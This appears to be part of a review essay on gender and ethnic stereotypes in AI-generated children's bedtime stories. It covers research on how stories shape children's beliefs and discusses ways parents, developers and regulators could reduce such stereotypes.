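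In *Boys are smart (and really dull and pretty average)*, Li and Bates (2025) repeated the photograph task in a series of studies with 737 children in China and Britain. Among 227 Chinese children averaging ten years old, 64% of girls and 67% of boys chose someone of their own gender as the smart one. Li and Bates then used the original photographs with 100 English children, averaging almost eight, and again found no support for the stereotype. In a later study of 210 English children, boys and girls didn't differ reliably either, and their answers didn't predict which careers interested them.

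Li and Bates could have missed a stereotype that appears at six and soon fades, because most of the children they studied were older than those in the original study. Such fading would be surprising, though, since Bian and colleagues' account implies that the stereotype should grow with age.

Research elsewhere in Asia partly supports the original finding. *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability in Japanese children* reports that Japanese children may acquire the stereotype at about age seven. In *The acquisition of the gender‐brilliance stereotype*, Zhao, Setoh and colleagues (2022) gave a timed sorting task to Chinese Singaporean adults and children aged 8 to 12, and found the stereotype in both groups. It was stronger in older children and in children whose parents also showed it. A child may be quicker to sort "genius" with men and still point to a woman when asked who is smart,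 so the choice of test could explain part of the disagreement.

The evidence was much stronger for the stereotype that women are nice. In Li and Bates' Chinese sample, 79% of girls and 69% of boys chose a woman as the "really, really nice" person. This stereotype also better matches the audits of generated stories, in which the clearest difference in vocabulary was that stories for daughters had more words about friendliness.

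### Experiments with stories

#### Learning who an activity is for

Seitz and colleagues tested whether preschoolers can learn a new stereotype from a story. They read 28 stories of about 119 words each to 40 German children aged three to six over three sessions. Every story mentioned an invented activity or object, such as "bilago", three times. In half the stories, the hero had a clearly male or female name and the other details were neutral. In the rest, the hero had an invented name, such as "Zure", and the story included details that children associate with boys or with girls.

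After each story, the child pointed to a picture of a boy, a girl, or both to show who the new thing was for. The researchers scored these answers 1, −1 and 0. The average was 0.51 higher after stories about a boy than after stories about a girl, equivalent to about a quarter of the answers changing from "for girls" to "for boys". Masculine details raised the average by only 0.18 compared with feminine ones.

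Four months later, the researchers read stories to the same children in which the hero's gender and the other details either agreed or conflicted. The hero's gender again had the stronger influence, although conflicting details weakened it. Girls were more interested in the new activity, and more willing to try it, when the hero was a girl. Boys showed no reliable preference for activities with a male hero.

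These stories didn't have to be stereotyped to affect children. A child who hears about a boy mending a boat may conclude that mending boats is for boys, even if the story never mentions girls. If generated stories work the same way, the hero's gender may matter more than whether the background includes a garden.

The experiment was small, however, and the children answered immediately after each story. They also heard the same question repeatedly, which could have prompted them to look for the answer in the hero's name. The results show that preschoolers can pick up an association from a very short story, but not whether the association lasts.

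#### Maths for boys, reading for girls

Block and colleagues studied a stereotype that many children already have. At a science centre on the Pacific coast of North America, they read two short stories to each of 336 children aged 6 to 11. Each story followed a boy and a girl from childhood to their careers. In the stereotyped version, the boy loves maths and becomes, for example, a maths professor, while the girl loves reading and becomes, for example, a writer. The counter-stereotyped version swaps their interests and careers, and a neutral version is about swimming and tennis.

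The children then took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort things into pairs of categories. A child presses one of two buttons for each picture of a boy or girl and each spoken word about maths or reading. In one round, boys share a button with maths, and in another with reading. A child who associates maths with boys is faster in the first of these rounds and gets a score above zero.

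| Stories the child heard | Average score |
|---|---|
| Boys like maths, girls like reading | 0.20 |
| Swimming and tennis | 0.10 |
| Girls like maths, boys like reading | 0.02 |

The stereotyped stories raised scores by 0.30 standard deviations (*d* = 0.30) compared with the neutral ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average child who heard the stereotyped stories scored higher than about 62% of those who heard the neutral ones. The gap between the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped groups was 0.49. Children who heard the counter-stereotyped stories scored 0.21 lower than those who heard the neutral ones, but chance could explain that difference.

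The comparison with neutral stories matters most for deciding whether stereotyped stories do harm, but it is the weakest part of the experiment. Block and colleagues randomly assigned children to the stereotyped or counter-stereotyped stories, but tested the neutral group a few months later. They used the same place and research assistants, and matched the children by age and gender. Even so, the groups could have differed in some other way.

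The stories had no detectable effect on how the children saw themselves in relation to maths. Block and colleagues ran a second timed test of whether children associated maths with "me", and asked them directly how much they liked maths and how good they were at it. Neither the test results nor the answers differed reliably between the groups. A child can apparently become quicker to associate maths with boys without liking maths any less, at least on the same day.

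In separate analyses of younger and older children, only those under about nine showed a clear effect. The difference between the age groups was too uncertain to rely on, but the results give no reason to think that younger listeners are less affected.

#### Mixed results from other experiments

In an earlier experiment, which Block and colleagues summarise, Galdi and colleagues found no such harm from stereotyped pictures. They gave six-year-olds a picture to colour. Girls who coloured a picture of a girl solving a maths problem while a boy failed had weaker associations between maths and boys afterwards. A picture of the boy succeeding and the girl failing didn't strengthen the association, and neither picture affected the boys.

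Other researchers have found that children's beliefs change more easily than their choices. Big Think, a website that covers research, describes an experiment in which children saw pictures of other children with their favourite toys. Those who saw a boy with a toy pony or a girl with a car became more open to the idea that anyone might like either toy. They were also more willing to play with the child in the picture, but their own choice of toys didn't change.

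In *The Variability and Flexibility of Gender-Typed Toy Play*, Green, Bigler and Catherwood (2004) observed eight preschoolers whose play was strongly gender-typed, making 203 observations over four months. They compared days when the children heard neutral stories with days when they heard counter-stereotyped ones. According to Seitz and colleagues, the children's play shifted after the counter-stereotyped stories, but only the girls' play shifted consistently. Comparing each child's play across days is a sensible way to study so few children, and it can show that a story sometimes changes how a child plays. But eight children are too few to establish how often that happens.

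Wording may affect children's gender stereotypes even when it doesn't mention gender. In *Maladaptive but malleable*, Wang, Cardarelli and colleagues studied 872 children aged four and five, mostly in the United States, to test whether language that presents scientists as a special kind of person contributes to stereotypes about gender and science. They concluded that language can modify these stereotypes. This is relevant to generated stories because many of the differences measured in them are in wording, though presenting scientists as a special kind of person is quite different from calling a heroine "gentle" slightly more often.

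*How the Type and Context of Children's Storybook Reading Relate to Select Empathy Skills* is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 21 studies of 2,293 children aged 2 to 10. It found that reading storybooks improved empathy overall, but of the four skills it examined separately, it found a reliable effect only on prosocial skills, such as helping. The analysis wasn't about stereotypes, but it suggests that a story may not change everything it touches on.

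Together, the experiments support a modest version of the claim that children absorb stereotypes from stories. A short story can change what children associate with boys or girls, at least for a few minutes, but the evidence that it changes how they see themselves is much weaker.

### What studies of Disney princesses found

Researchers follow children over time to study the effects of years of stories, which single-session experiments can't show. Some of the most relevant of these studies are on Disney princesses.

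Coyne and colleagues studied 198 American children who were almost five on average. Parents reported how often their child watched princess films and played with princess toys, and how strongly the child identified with a favourite princess. The researchers combined these answers into one measure of engagement. A year later, the parents reported on their child's toys, activities and traits.

Girls who were more engaged with princesses at the start showed more stereotypically feminine behaviour a year later, even after the researchers accounted for their initial behaviour. Girls one standard deviation higher in engagement were 0.65 standard deviations higher in later feminine behaviour, with the other factors held constant. For boys the difference was 0.41 standard deviations, but chance could explain it. Engagement with princesses didn't predict how girls felt about their bodies.

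A later study by Coyne and another team complicated this result. Ellwood (2021) reports in *Longitudinal study suggests Disney princess culture has a positive impact* that the researchers began with 307 children and retested 155 of them five years later, at an average age of ten.

| | Study published in 2016 | Study published in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 198 in both rounds | 307 at the start, 155 at the end |
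| Time between rounds | About one year | Five years |
| Who reported the later results | Parents | Children |
| Later feminine behaviour | More among engaged girls | No link |
| Attitudes to gender roles | Not measured | More egalitarian among engaged girls |
| Later body esteem | No link for girls | Higher among engaged children |

In the longer study, children who had been more engaged with princesses were also less likely to accept traditional ideas about masculinity, such as the belief that people should hide their emotions. Coyne told BYU News (*BYU study finds that princess culture can heal toxic masculinity over time*) that the earlier study had found a negative short-term effect, but that "this changes over time".

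The studies don't establish that the effect reversed. Ten-year-olds answered questions about their own behaviour and beliefs in the later study, while parents answered questions about toys and games in the earlier one. A girl can love dressing up at six and believe at ten that women should have the same careers as men. Half of the children had also dropped out by the second round of the longer study, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

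#### Why these links are weak evidence of cause

A link between princesses and later behaviour can arise even if the princesses have no effect. Suppose 100 girls have families that encourage traditionally feminine play and 100 have families that don't. In the first group, 80 girls hear princess stories, compared with 20 in the second. Whether or not they hear the stories, 60% of girls in the first group and 30% in the second mostly play with dolls. Yet across both groups, 54% of the girls who hear princess stories mostly play with dolls, compared with 36% of those who don't.

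Coyne and colleagues controlled for income, education, television time and the child's earlier behaviour, which reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. Parents who encourage feminine play when a girl is five will probably still do so when she is six, and that could change her behaviour whatever she watches.

How girls feel about their looks can also affect how much they engage with princesses. In the 2016 study, girls with lower body esteem at the start were slightly more engaged with princesses a year later. Researchers who measured both at the same time could have mistaken this link for evidence that princesses make girls unhappy with their looks.

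The measures in the 2016 study also overlap. Parents reported on their children's play, and playing with princess toys counted as princess engagement, while playing with dolls and dressing up counted as feminine behaviour. A girl who puts on a princess dress and plays with a Cinderella doll scores highly on both. Some of the link may therefore show only that girls who like princess toys go on liking them.

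Films and toys may also affect children differently from stories. Jane Shawcroft studied the body sizes of Disney princesses and young children's body esteem. She told PsyPost that all the positive effects she found came from children playing princess, not from just watching the films (*New psychology research sheds light on the link between different Disney princesses*, 2023). Listening to a bedtime story is more like watching a film than playing princess, unless the child later acts the story out.

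A meta-analysis of 30 studies, which Coyne and colleagues cite, found that watching television can develop and reinforce children's attitudes about gender stereotypes. It adds to the evidence from the princess studies that media can influence children. But it dates from 1996 and covers television, so it doesn't help much in judging how much a bedtime story contributes.

### Stories about ethnicity and culture

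The evidence on ethnic portrayals is thinner than the evidence on gender, and it mostly concerns stories that reduce bias. Block and colleagues summarise two studies that looked at racial bias rather than maths or reading. Researchers read short stories about admirable Black people to elementary-school children, then used timed tests to measure how strongly the children associated white people with "good" and Black people with "bad". The stories weakened these associations, in one of the studies for up to an hour.

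In this work, the stories affected children aged about 9 to 12 but not those aged 5 to 8. If that difference is real, racial attitudes are hardest to change with a story at the age when children are most likely to hear one at bedtime. In the maths experiment, by contrast, the younger children showed the clearer effect. Block and colleagues suggest that younger children may notice gender more readily, or find it more relevant to themselves.

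Unlike the stereotyped maths stories, attempts to change racial attitudes didn't make existing bias worse. A few minutes of unfavourable portrayal may add little to what children have already absorbed, or the experiments may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small increase in bias.

These experiments on racial attitudes measured whether children see a group as good or bad. The audits of generated stories raise a different worry, that a group always appears in the same setting or with the same few traits. A child who hears that Egyptian families live in the desert may think well of Egyptians but not realize that many live in cities such as Cairo. The experiments can't show whether a year of desert stories would leave a British child believing that Egyptians all live in the desert, or make an Egyptian child in London feel that the stories are about somebody else.

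Stereotypes about ability extend beyond gender. *The Brilliance–Belonging Model*, a review of research on beliefs about intelligence, reports that people associate brilliance more with white people and with those from richer backgrounds. This is a reason to worry about stories in which wealthy children are creative and working-class children are diligent, but it isn't evidence that such stories pass the belief on to children.

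### When the story is about the child

Many generated stories star the child who hears them, and there is reason to expect this to make the stories more influential. Coyne and colleagues draw on social cognitive theory, in which children learn partly by copying role models. They learn best from role models who are attractive, of their own gender, and rewarded for what they do. A hero with the child's own name, face and pet rabbit would seem an ideal role model. Block and colleagues add that people learn things faster when those things are relevant to themselves.

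Seitz and colleagues' results offer some indirect support, since girls were more willing to try an activity when the hero was a girl. But matching the hero's gender personalises a story only slightly. None of the experiments above put the child's own name or picture in the story, so they can't show how much more a child would learn from a story that did.

Personalisation might also change what the child learns. Block and colleagues' stories showed boys who loved maths alongside girls who loved reading, and the contrast encouraged children to generalise about boys and girls. If a girl called Maya hears a story in which she comforts a lost kitten, she may learn that she is the kind of person who looks after animals without concluding that this is what girls do. The risk would then be to how she sees herself. The maths stories didn't measurably change children's views of themselves, but they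 were about strangers, so they are a poor test of what a personalised story could do.

A child also knows more about herself than about an invented character. If Maya hates kittens and spends her days digging for worms, she may object that the story is wrong. A younger child, or one unsure whether she is good at something, may be easier to persuade.

Personalisation can help too. Models rarely make a talking animal female when the prompt doesn't specify its sex, but a parent who puts a daughter in the story guarantees that it has a heroine. Seitz and colleagues' evidence suggests that this alone could make a girl keener to try whatever the heroine does. A story in which Maya builds a boat may do more for her than the same story about a male bear, even if the narrator describes her with stereotyped words such as "gentle".

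### From experimental stories to generated ones

The stories in these experiments came from people, so the results don't directly measure what children believe after hearing a story by a language model. Applying the results to generated stories requires assumptions about how strong the stereotypes are, how often the child hears them, and what the parent does.

#### How strong the stereotypes are

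The experimental stories stereotyped boys and girls much more bluntly than generated stories do on average. In Block and colleagues' stereotyped version, both boys loved maths, both girls loved reading, and all four built careers on the subject they loved. Generated stories for sons have only 8.5% more agency words than those for daughters.

As a rough illustration, suppose that 55% of the heroes in sons' stories solve the problem, compared with 45% in daughters' stories, a gap of ten percentage points. The gap between Block and colleagues' stereotyped and counter-stereotyped stories was in effect a hundred points, and the result was a *d* of 0.49. If the effect shrank in proportion to the gap, it would be about 0.05, and researchers would need around 6,500 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

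Nobody has shown that subtler stereotypes have proportionally smaller effects, and some patterns in generated stories are obvious, such as the scarcity of female animals or the mountains in nearly every story for a Tajik family. A plot in which a prince rescues the heroine is about as blunt as one in which a boy becomes a maths professor, whatever its wording. The experiments are a better guide to the effects of these patterns than to those of a small shift in vocabulary.

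These studies are less useful for judging what happens when stories leave a group out, because their stories always included that group. The study by Seitz and colleagues comes closest to addressing this. If girls are less keen to try an activity when the hero is male, hearing many stories about male foxes and bears might leave them with fewer activities they want to try.

#### How often children hear them

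Children in the maths experiment got two stories each, whereas a child who hears a generated story every night gets 365 a year. Block and colleagues argue that repeated stories could have stronger or more lasting effects and cite research in which television programmes with counter-stereotyped characters reduced children's racial bias for up to four weeks.

Short-lived effects could also matter. Block and colleagues mention research on adults in which the effects of several methods for reducing racial bias disappeared within a day. If a stereotyped story had an effect that lasted about as long, a similar story every night would keep renewing it, so the child would rarely be free of the effect even though it never grew. Children might also stop paying attention to a pattern they have heard fifty times, in which case the first few stories would account for most of the effect.

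Children will also meet similar stereotypes in picture books, in films and at nursery. Each generated story therefore adds little to their total exposure, and it may replace a book that was at least as stereotyped.

#### What the parent does

In most of the experiments, a researcher read the story and didn't discuss the stereotype. At home, a parent can laugh at a helpless princess, change her lines, or ask the child why the princess doesn't climb down herself. These responses might make generated stories less harmful than the ones in the experiments.

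The princess research suggests that parents' involvement doesn't always help. In Coyne and colleagues' 2016 study, engagement with princesses predicted later feminine behaviour only among children whose parents often talked to them about what they watched. The researchers didn't ask what the parents said. Many parents regard Disney princesses as safe, so some may have praised the dresses without questioning the plot. A father who asks for a princess story because he thinks his daughter ought to like princesses may well read it to her just as uncritically.

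## Ways to reduce stereotypes in generated stories

Parents choose the prompt, see the story before their child does, and can talk about it with the child, so the easiest remedies are available at home. Researchers have tested only a few of these remedies, mostly on stories that no child heard.

### Changing the request

The simplest change is to leave the child's gender out of the prompt. If the prompt gives no hint of whether the story is for a daughter or a son, the model can't write differently for the two. But when Masoudian and colleagues asked GPT-4o for simple children's stories without mentioning gender, about 72% of the gendered words were male. A parent who only deletes "daughter" may therefore get fewer stereotypically feminine details, such as flowers, but more male characters.

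It is better to replace the cue with something the model can use. Here is one request with two revisions:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | Write a bedtime story for my five-year-old daughter. We're an Egyptian family. |
| First revision | Write a bedtime story for a five-year-old who loves trains. We're an Egyptian family living in Cairo. |
| Second revision | Write a bedtime story for a five-year-old who loves trains. The hero is Salma, a girl in present-day Cairo. The last train home breaks down, and she works out why and fixes it. Her brother Omar comforts the frightened passengers. |

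The first revision replaces the child's gender with an interest and adds a city. No audit has tested city names, but the 2024 models set fewer stories in deserts when the prompt used "Egyptian" instead of "Middle-Eastern", so more precise wording may help. The second revision specifies who the hero is and what each character does. The evidence for this step is limited but encouraging. In the Spanish-language study of six stories, the models wrote characters who broke stereotypes when prompted to do so.

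Naming a quality without saying which character has it is less reliable. When Masoudian and colleagues added one attribute to the prompt, such as empathy or a bad ending, the male share of GPT-4o's gendered words fell from 72% to 64% on average. Adding a second attribute barely changed the share. The size of the drop is doubtful. The average is hard to reconcile with their figures of 61% for stereotypically female traits and 76% for male ones, unless the four neutral attributes produced mostly female stories. In the smallest DeepSeek model, the male share rose from 47% to 59%. Across the models, pairing a stereotypically male trait with a female one roughly cancelled their effects. "A story about courage and kindness" may therefore have a more even cast than "a story about courage", but it could still make only the boys courageous.

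Parents can also ask for several versions and choose one. If a third of a model's stories have a heroine who solves the problem, three versions give a 70% chance of at least one such story. This works badly for rare characters. At the 2.2% rate of female animals in *Neutrality Bites*, even 30 versions would give only about a 50% chance of at least one female animal, and typing "she" is much quicker. Requesting each version separately also helps. In the job-story experiment described below, a request for one story often produced more than 800 words, while a request for 24 produced one to three sentences each.

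#### After the story appears

Parents can check a finished story for gender stereotypes by swapping the characters' genders. If Omar fixes the train while Salma comforts the passengers, a parent can reverse the names and see whether anything now sounds odd. This is more useful than comparing one story for a daughter with one for a son, because it tests the story itself, while a single pair of stories can't show whether a model is biased.

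Swapping the characters' genders while reading is safer than asking the model to do it. In *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?*, Chance, Yin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 swap the genders in fairy-tale passages. One of the researchers rated the quality of a sample of 50 swaps at 4.08 out of 5. The model often failed to turn "father" into "mother", and it treated "pink" and "blue" as a gendered pair. Sometimes it changed the plot, so that a heroine stayed away from a war the original hero fought in. The sample still got full marks for keeping the storyline consistent, so such changes were probably rare. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model by now.

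How parents can edit a story depends on the app. According to Google's *Gemini Storybook* page, users can't edit a book's text directly. They ask for a change, and Gemini makes a new version with all new pictures. A parent who objects to one line then has to check the whole book again, so it may be easier to change the line while reading aloud.

The evidence on discussing stories with children comes from printed books. Chance and colleagues summarise work by Hayik (2015) in which young girls who read anti-sexist picture books began to question the gender biases in their own lives. Discussing a generated story helps only if the parent notices the stereotype.

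### Asking the model to explain and correct itself

The best-documented prompting method comes from *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, by Dimgba, Oba and colleagues. They asked three models for batches of 24 very short stories about meeting people in each of 25 occupational groups. Their method, which they call BAME, has three steps:

1. Generate a batch and count the characters by gender and ethnicity.
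2. Show the model the counts and ask it to explain them.
3. Ask for a new batch with an equal and balanced mix, and paste the model's explanation into the prompt.

They compared this with a plain request and with a request that simply asked for an equal and balanced mix. The table gives the share of occupational groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men:

| Model | Plain request | Request for balance | BAME |
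|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

BAME was the best method for Claude, but asking for balance worked better for the other two models. When BAME was used with GPT-4 Turbo, women were the majority in 68% of the groups and men were the majority in none.

There was little gender imbalance to correct. If a model chose each character's gender by coin toss, only 16% of batches would split exactly 12–12, so even the plain requests produced more balance than chance would. This is probably because a model writing 24 stories in one reply can take account of the characters it has already used, which it can't do when a parent opens a new chat each night.

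Characters' ethnicities were less evenly distributed. The researchers aimed for 25% each of characters of European, African, Hispanic or Latino, and Asian or Pacific Islander descent. They measured the distance from this target by adding the four gaps and halving the total. For example, a cast of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% has gaps of 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, so it scores 20%. GPT-4 Turbo's distance from the target fell only from 23.5% to 20.3%.

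BAME balanced combinations of ethnicity and gender, such as Hispanic women, better than a prompt that only asked for balance. Each of the eight combinations had a target of 12.5%. In Claude's stories, they ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 times that target with the simpler prompt and from 0.7 to 1.3 times with BAME. But the final BAME prompt, unlike the simpler one, also asked for balanced genders within each ethnicity. That request alone could account for the improvement, even if the model's explanation contributed nothing.

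The experiment mostly measured who appears in the stories, which is only part of what makes a story stereotyped. Dimgba and colleagues also compared how characters were described. Claude's words for Asian and Pacific Islander characters shifted from ones like "patient" and "explained" to ones like "led" and "optimized", but they looked only at the most frequent words and didn't test whether the shift could be due to chance. The stories were also about adults at work. A plain request for balance often works and is easy for a parent to make, while counting 24 characters and questioning the model about them is more practical for an app developer.

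### Supplying cultural detail

Some tools try to fix vague or foreign-looking stories by giving the model more cultural information. *Kahani* (Hamna, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2024) describes one for Indian users, built from GPT-4 Turbo and an image generator. The tool first lists what the user's prompt implies about place, religion and customs, then writes the story, describes the characters, plans four scenes and draws them. In its story about a girl's train journey from Thiruvananthapuram to Pune, the girl's bag contains jackfruit chips and a comic book, while ChatGPT's version has "lush greenery" and soothing rain.

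Eighteen people from different regions of India each compared two pairs of stories. They judged Kahani's story to be as good as or better than ChatGPT's in 27 of the 36 comparisons. This figure includes ties, so it doesn't show how often people preferred Kahani.

Hamna and colleagues measured cultural relevance, accuracy and the number of culturally specific items, but not stereotypes. A tool that adds cultural items could easily add clichés. In their worked example, about a girl called Preeti who explores an abandoned building, the first step adds that she is "possibly Hindu" and that the building might evoke superstitions "common in Indian culture". The sample prompt mentioned neither religion nor superstition. Every story also follows the same arc, from an introduction through a conflict and a climax to an uplifting end. The national tales that Rettberg and Wigers collected show that better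 details don't necessarily give a story a different plot.

### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs*, Shen, Gilda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on 2,580 stories for beginning readers. The fine-tuned models' stories were mostly easier to read than GPT-4o's and had toxicity scores close to zero.

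The study does not cover stereotypes. The researchers measured reading level, sentence complexity, coherence, predictability, repetition and toxicity. They trained small models on stories from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the models could have learned any stereotypes in those stories. In one version, they kept only the 996 stories that were at least average on five of these measures, but a stereotyped story, such as one about a helpless princess, would have passed if it was simple, coherent and polite. A children's model can therefore be safe and readable without being any less stereotyped.

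*Crafting Culturally Aligned Narratives* describes models fine-tuned on 714 Arabic children's stories, which experts judged for cultural and moral alignment. A model that learns from Arabic stories may rely less on an outsider's idea of Arab life, but it can also learn the gender roles in those stories.

Another approach is to train on each story twice, once with the genders swapped. Chance and colleagues tried this with a model that answers questions about fairy tales. Trained on the originals, it scored 65.3 on ordinary tales and 64.4 on swapped ones. After training on an equal mixture, it scored about 65 on both. This shows that a model can become less dependent on the characters' genders, but the task was answering questions, not writing stories. They also ran a small case study of generated stories, using either an original passage or a swapped one as the prompt, and concluded that swapped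 passages can make stories more inclusive. According to *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, one person judged 30 pairs.

### Why neutral wording isn't enough

Leaving characters' gender unspecified can be a good choice for a single story, since a child can decide for herself whether the bear is a girl, but it works badly as a developer's general rule for avoiding gender stereotypes. Models use neutral wording for many talking animals, yet almost all the animals that do get a gender are male. The rule therefore leaves most of the male heroes in place and hardly any female ones.

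Neutral wording doesn't add many non-binary characters either. Imani Finkley told the University of Washington that the models used "they" for a single animal character only twice in 23,800 stories, compared with about 3% of stories written by people.

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh suggest varying characters' gender across many stories. In a hundred stories about a bear, perhaps 45 of the bears would be female, 45 male and ten non-binary or unspecified. No single story has to be balanced, so one could still be about two brothers or a convent of mice.

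A developer would need to balance pronouns and also vary who rescues, who is frightened, who is clever and who comforts, independently of gender. If 45 bears are female and all of them bake, the count looks fair but the stories still repeat the stereotype. *Neutrality Bites* cites work by Mickel and colleagues in which models continued to describe women and men differently even after women appeared more often.

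Finkley, Li and Walsh want developers to reduce stereotypes in post-training, but they didn't test a method. A simpler approach would be for an app to use ordinary code to pick the hero's gender and role at random and add them to the prompt, since models are poor at choosing evenly between options. This would be cheap to build and easy to audit.

#### Whose distribution is right

Spreading roles across groups means deciding the proportions. An even split is the obvious choice for girls and boys, but ethnicity is harder. Dimgba and colleagues gave four groups 25% each, arguing that equal shares make underrepresented groups visible. By the figures they quote, Asian Americans are 6.3% of the US population, so this target would overrepresent them about fourfold there. The researchers also counted Middle Eastern characters as Asian and had no clear category for Jewish characters. Using population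 shares would avoid the overrepresentation but leave small groups nearly invisible, and a company would have to choose which country's population to match.

I don't think any formula settles what counts as fair representation, but developers may not need one for bedtime stories. The worst patterns, such as 8 female bears in 3,400 stories, are so lopsided that developers could improve on them without agreeing on a target.

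#### Whether a model should override a parent

If a father asks for a story in which a prince rescues his daughter from a tower, the model should write it. Parents have always chosen their children's stories, and a chatbot that gave the princess a sword without telling him would be substituting its developer's taste for his. The principle proposed by Muthukumarana and colleagues is compatible with this, because it applies only when the parent hasn't said what the child likes.

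Spreading roles is therefore best as a default for whatever the parent leaves open. It can be hard to decide what that includes. A request for "a princess story" specifies a princess but not who deals with the dragon. A model could reasonably vary that, and the parent can still ask for the prince. However, a developer has good reason to refuse requests that demean other people, such as one for a story in which the villains are villains because of their religion.

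### The case for deliberate personalization

Personal details can also make up for a shortage of published books. British publishers produce very few children's books with a main character of Middle Eastern or North African heritage, but a parent who asks a model for a story about Salma and a broken train can later ask for more stories about her.

Educators call books in which readers recognise themselves "mirror books". For *MirrorStories*, Yunusov, Sidat and Emami (2024) generated 1,500 such stories, each built around a name, age, gender, ethnicity, interest and moral. They asked 26 students to compare three stories: one of Aesop's fables, a generic generated story, and a generated story about someone like themselves. The personalised stories averaged 4.22 out of 5, compared with 3.37 for the generic ones. Readers understood the moral equally well in all three.

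Personalization also made the stories less alike. The personalized stories scored 4.71 on a standard index of vocabulary diversity, compared with 4.42 for the generic generated stories and 4.13 for the fables. Adding only a child's interest raised the generic stories' score to 4.59. A higher temperature had a similar effect, but the stories began to lose coherence. Mentioning an interest, such as trains, may give parents more varied stories that also suit their child better.

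These results are limited because the judges were students, not small children, and Aesop's fables are a weaker comparison than a good modern picture book. One of the four ratings was how personal the story felt, which strongly favoured the personalized stories. Yunusov and colleagues write that they regularly audited the stories for potential biases, but they give no results. In a separate test, they told the models not to state the character's identity outright, and readers still identified the ethnicity 94% of the time. They count this as success, but the models may have signalled ethnicity with the same names, foods and festivals that worry auditors.

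Later work involves real families. The tool that Lee and colleagues gave to parents of autistic children lets them add the child's own friends, belongings and places to a story, and shows what happens if the hero makes a good or a bad choice. Families read an average of 4.25 stories a day, and parents became more confident about guiding their child's behaviour. In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) put a storytelling robot in the homes of ten children aged four to six for eight days. Each day, the robot worked up to four words chosen by the parents into stories on themes the child liked, and the researchers report early evidence that this supported language development. Neither study measured stereotypes, but both tools personalized stories for each child in ways a printed book cannot.

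Chance and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Westland in which girls and boys aged 9 to 11 benefited from stories whose hero shared their gender.

Critics reply that the stories aren't good enough to deserve the credit. Publishers Weekly (2025) quotes one, Foley, who found Gemini Storybook's stories "fairly flat and soulless" and joked that the app protects parents from "the ordeal of having to interact with children". Many generated stories are flat, but whether the app replaces interaction depends on the parent. A mother and daughter interact a good deal when they invent Salma together, argue about what is wrong with the train and then read the result. For a child with almost no books about anyone like her, even a flat story about Salma may be worth having alongside better books about other people.

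### What developers and regulators do

Companies' policies for children mostly concern safety. When minors are signed in to Gemini, Google adds filters meant to limit inappropriate content and stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or playing a harmful character. Google warns that these filters are "not perfect". Storybook is only for adults, so parents who use it on their own accounts don't get the extra filters. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* also includes the aim of respecting each family's relationship with technology, which fits better with adjustable defaults than with overriding parents.

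Outside reviewers have similar priorities. Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* advises that children under five shouldn't use chatbots and that those aged 6 to 13 need close supervision, citing inappropriate and unsafe content. That advice is about children who use the chatbot themselves, and it doesn't help parents check the stories they generate for stereotypes such as passive heroines.

Developers publish some bias tests, such as multiple-choice benchmarks and OpenAI's study of users' names, but parents would learn more from results on matched bedtime-story prompts. Companies could also change their example prompts. Google's sample prompt mentions "daughters", which teaches parents to mention gender when the children's interests would be more useful.

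The legal rules that apply to these stories mainly concern labelling and manipulation. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to mark generated text and pictures so that software can detect them. Parents who make a story at home for their own child do not have to label it. A label could help someone who buys a generated book without knowing it, but it would show only how the book was made. The Act also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban is very unlikely to cover stories that repeatedly portray princesses as gentle.

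A rule against toxic content can apply to a single story that contains an insult or a graphic threat, but a rule against stereotypes would have to apply to the model, because one story about a princess is harmless and nine hundred are a problem. A regulator would need to specify the prompts, the number of stories, what to count and how large a gap is acceptable. A legal limit on the gap would be premature because word counts match readers' impressions so poorly. Requiring companies to publish the results and a sample of the stories would be easier to justify.
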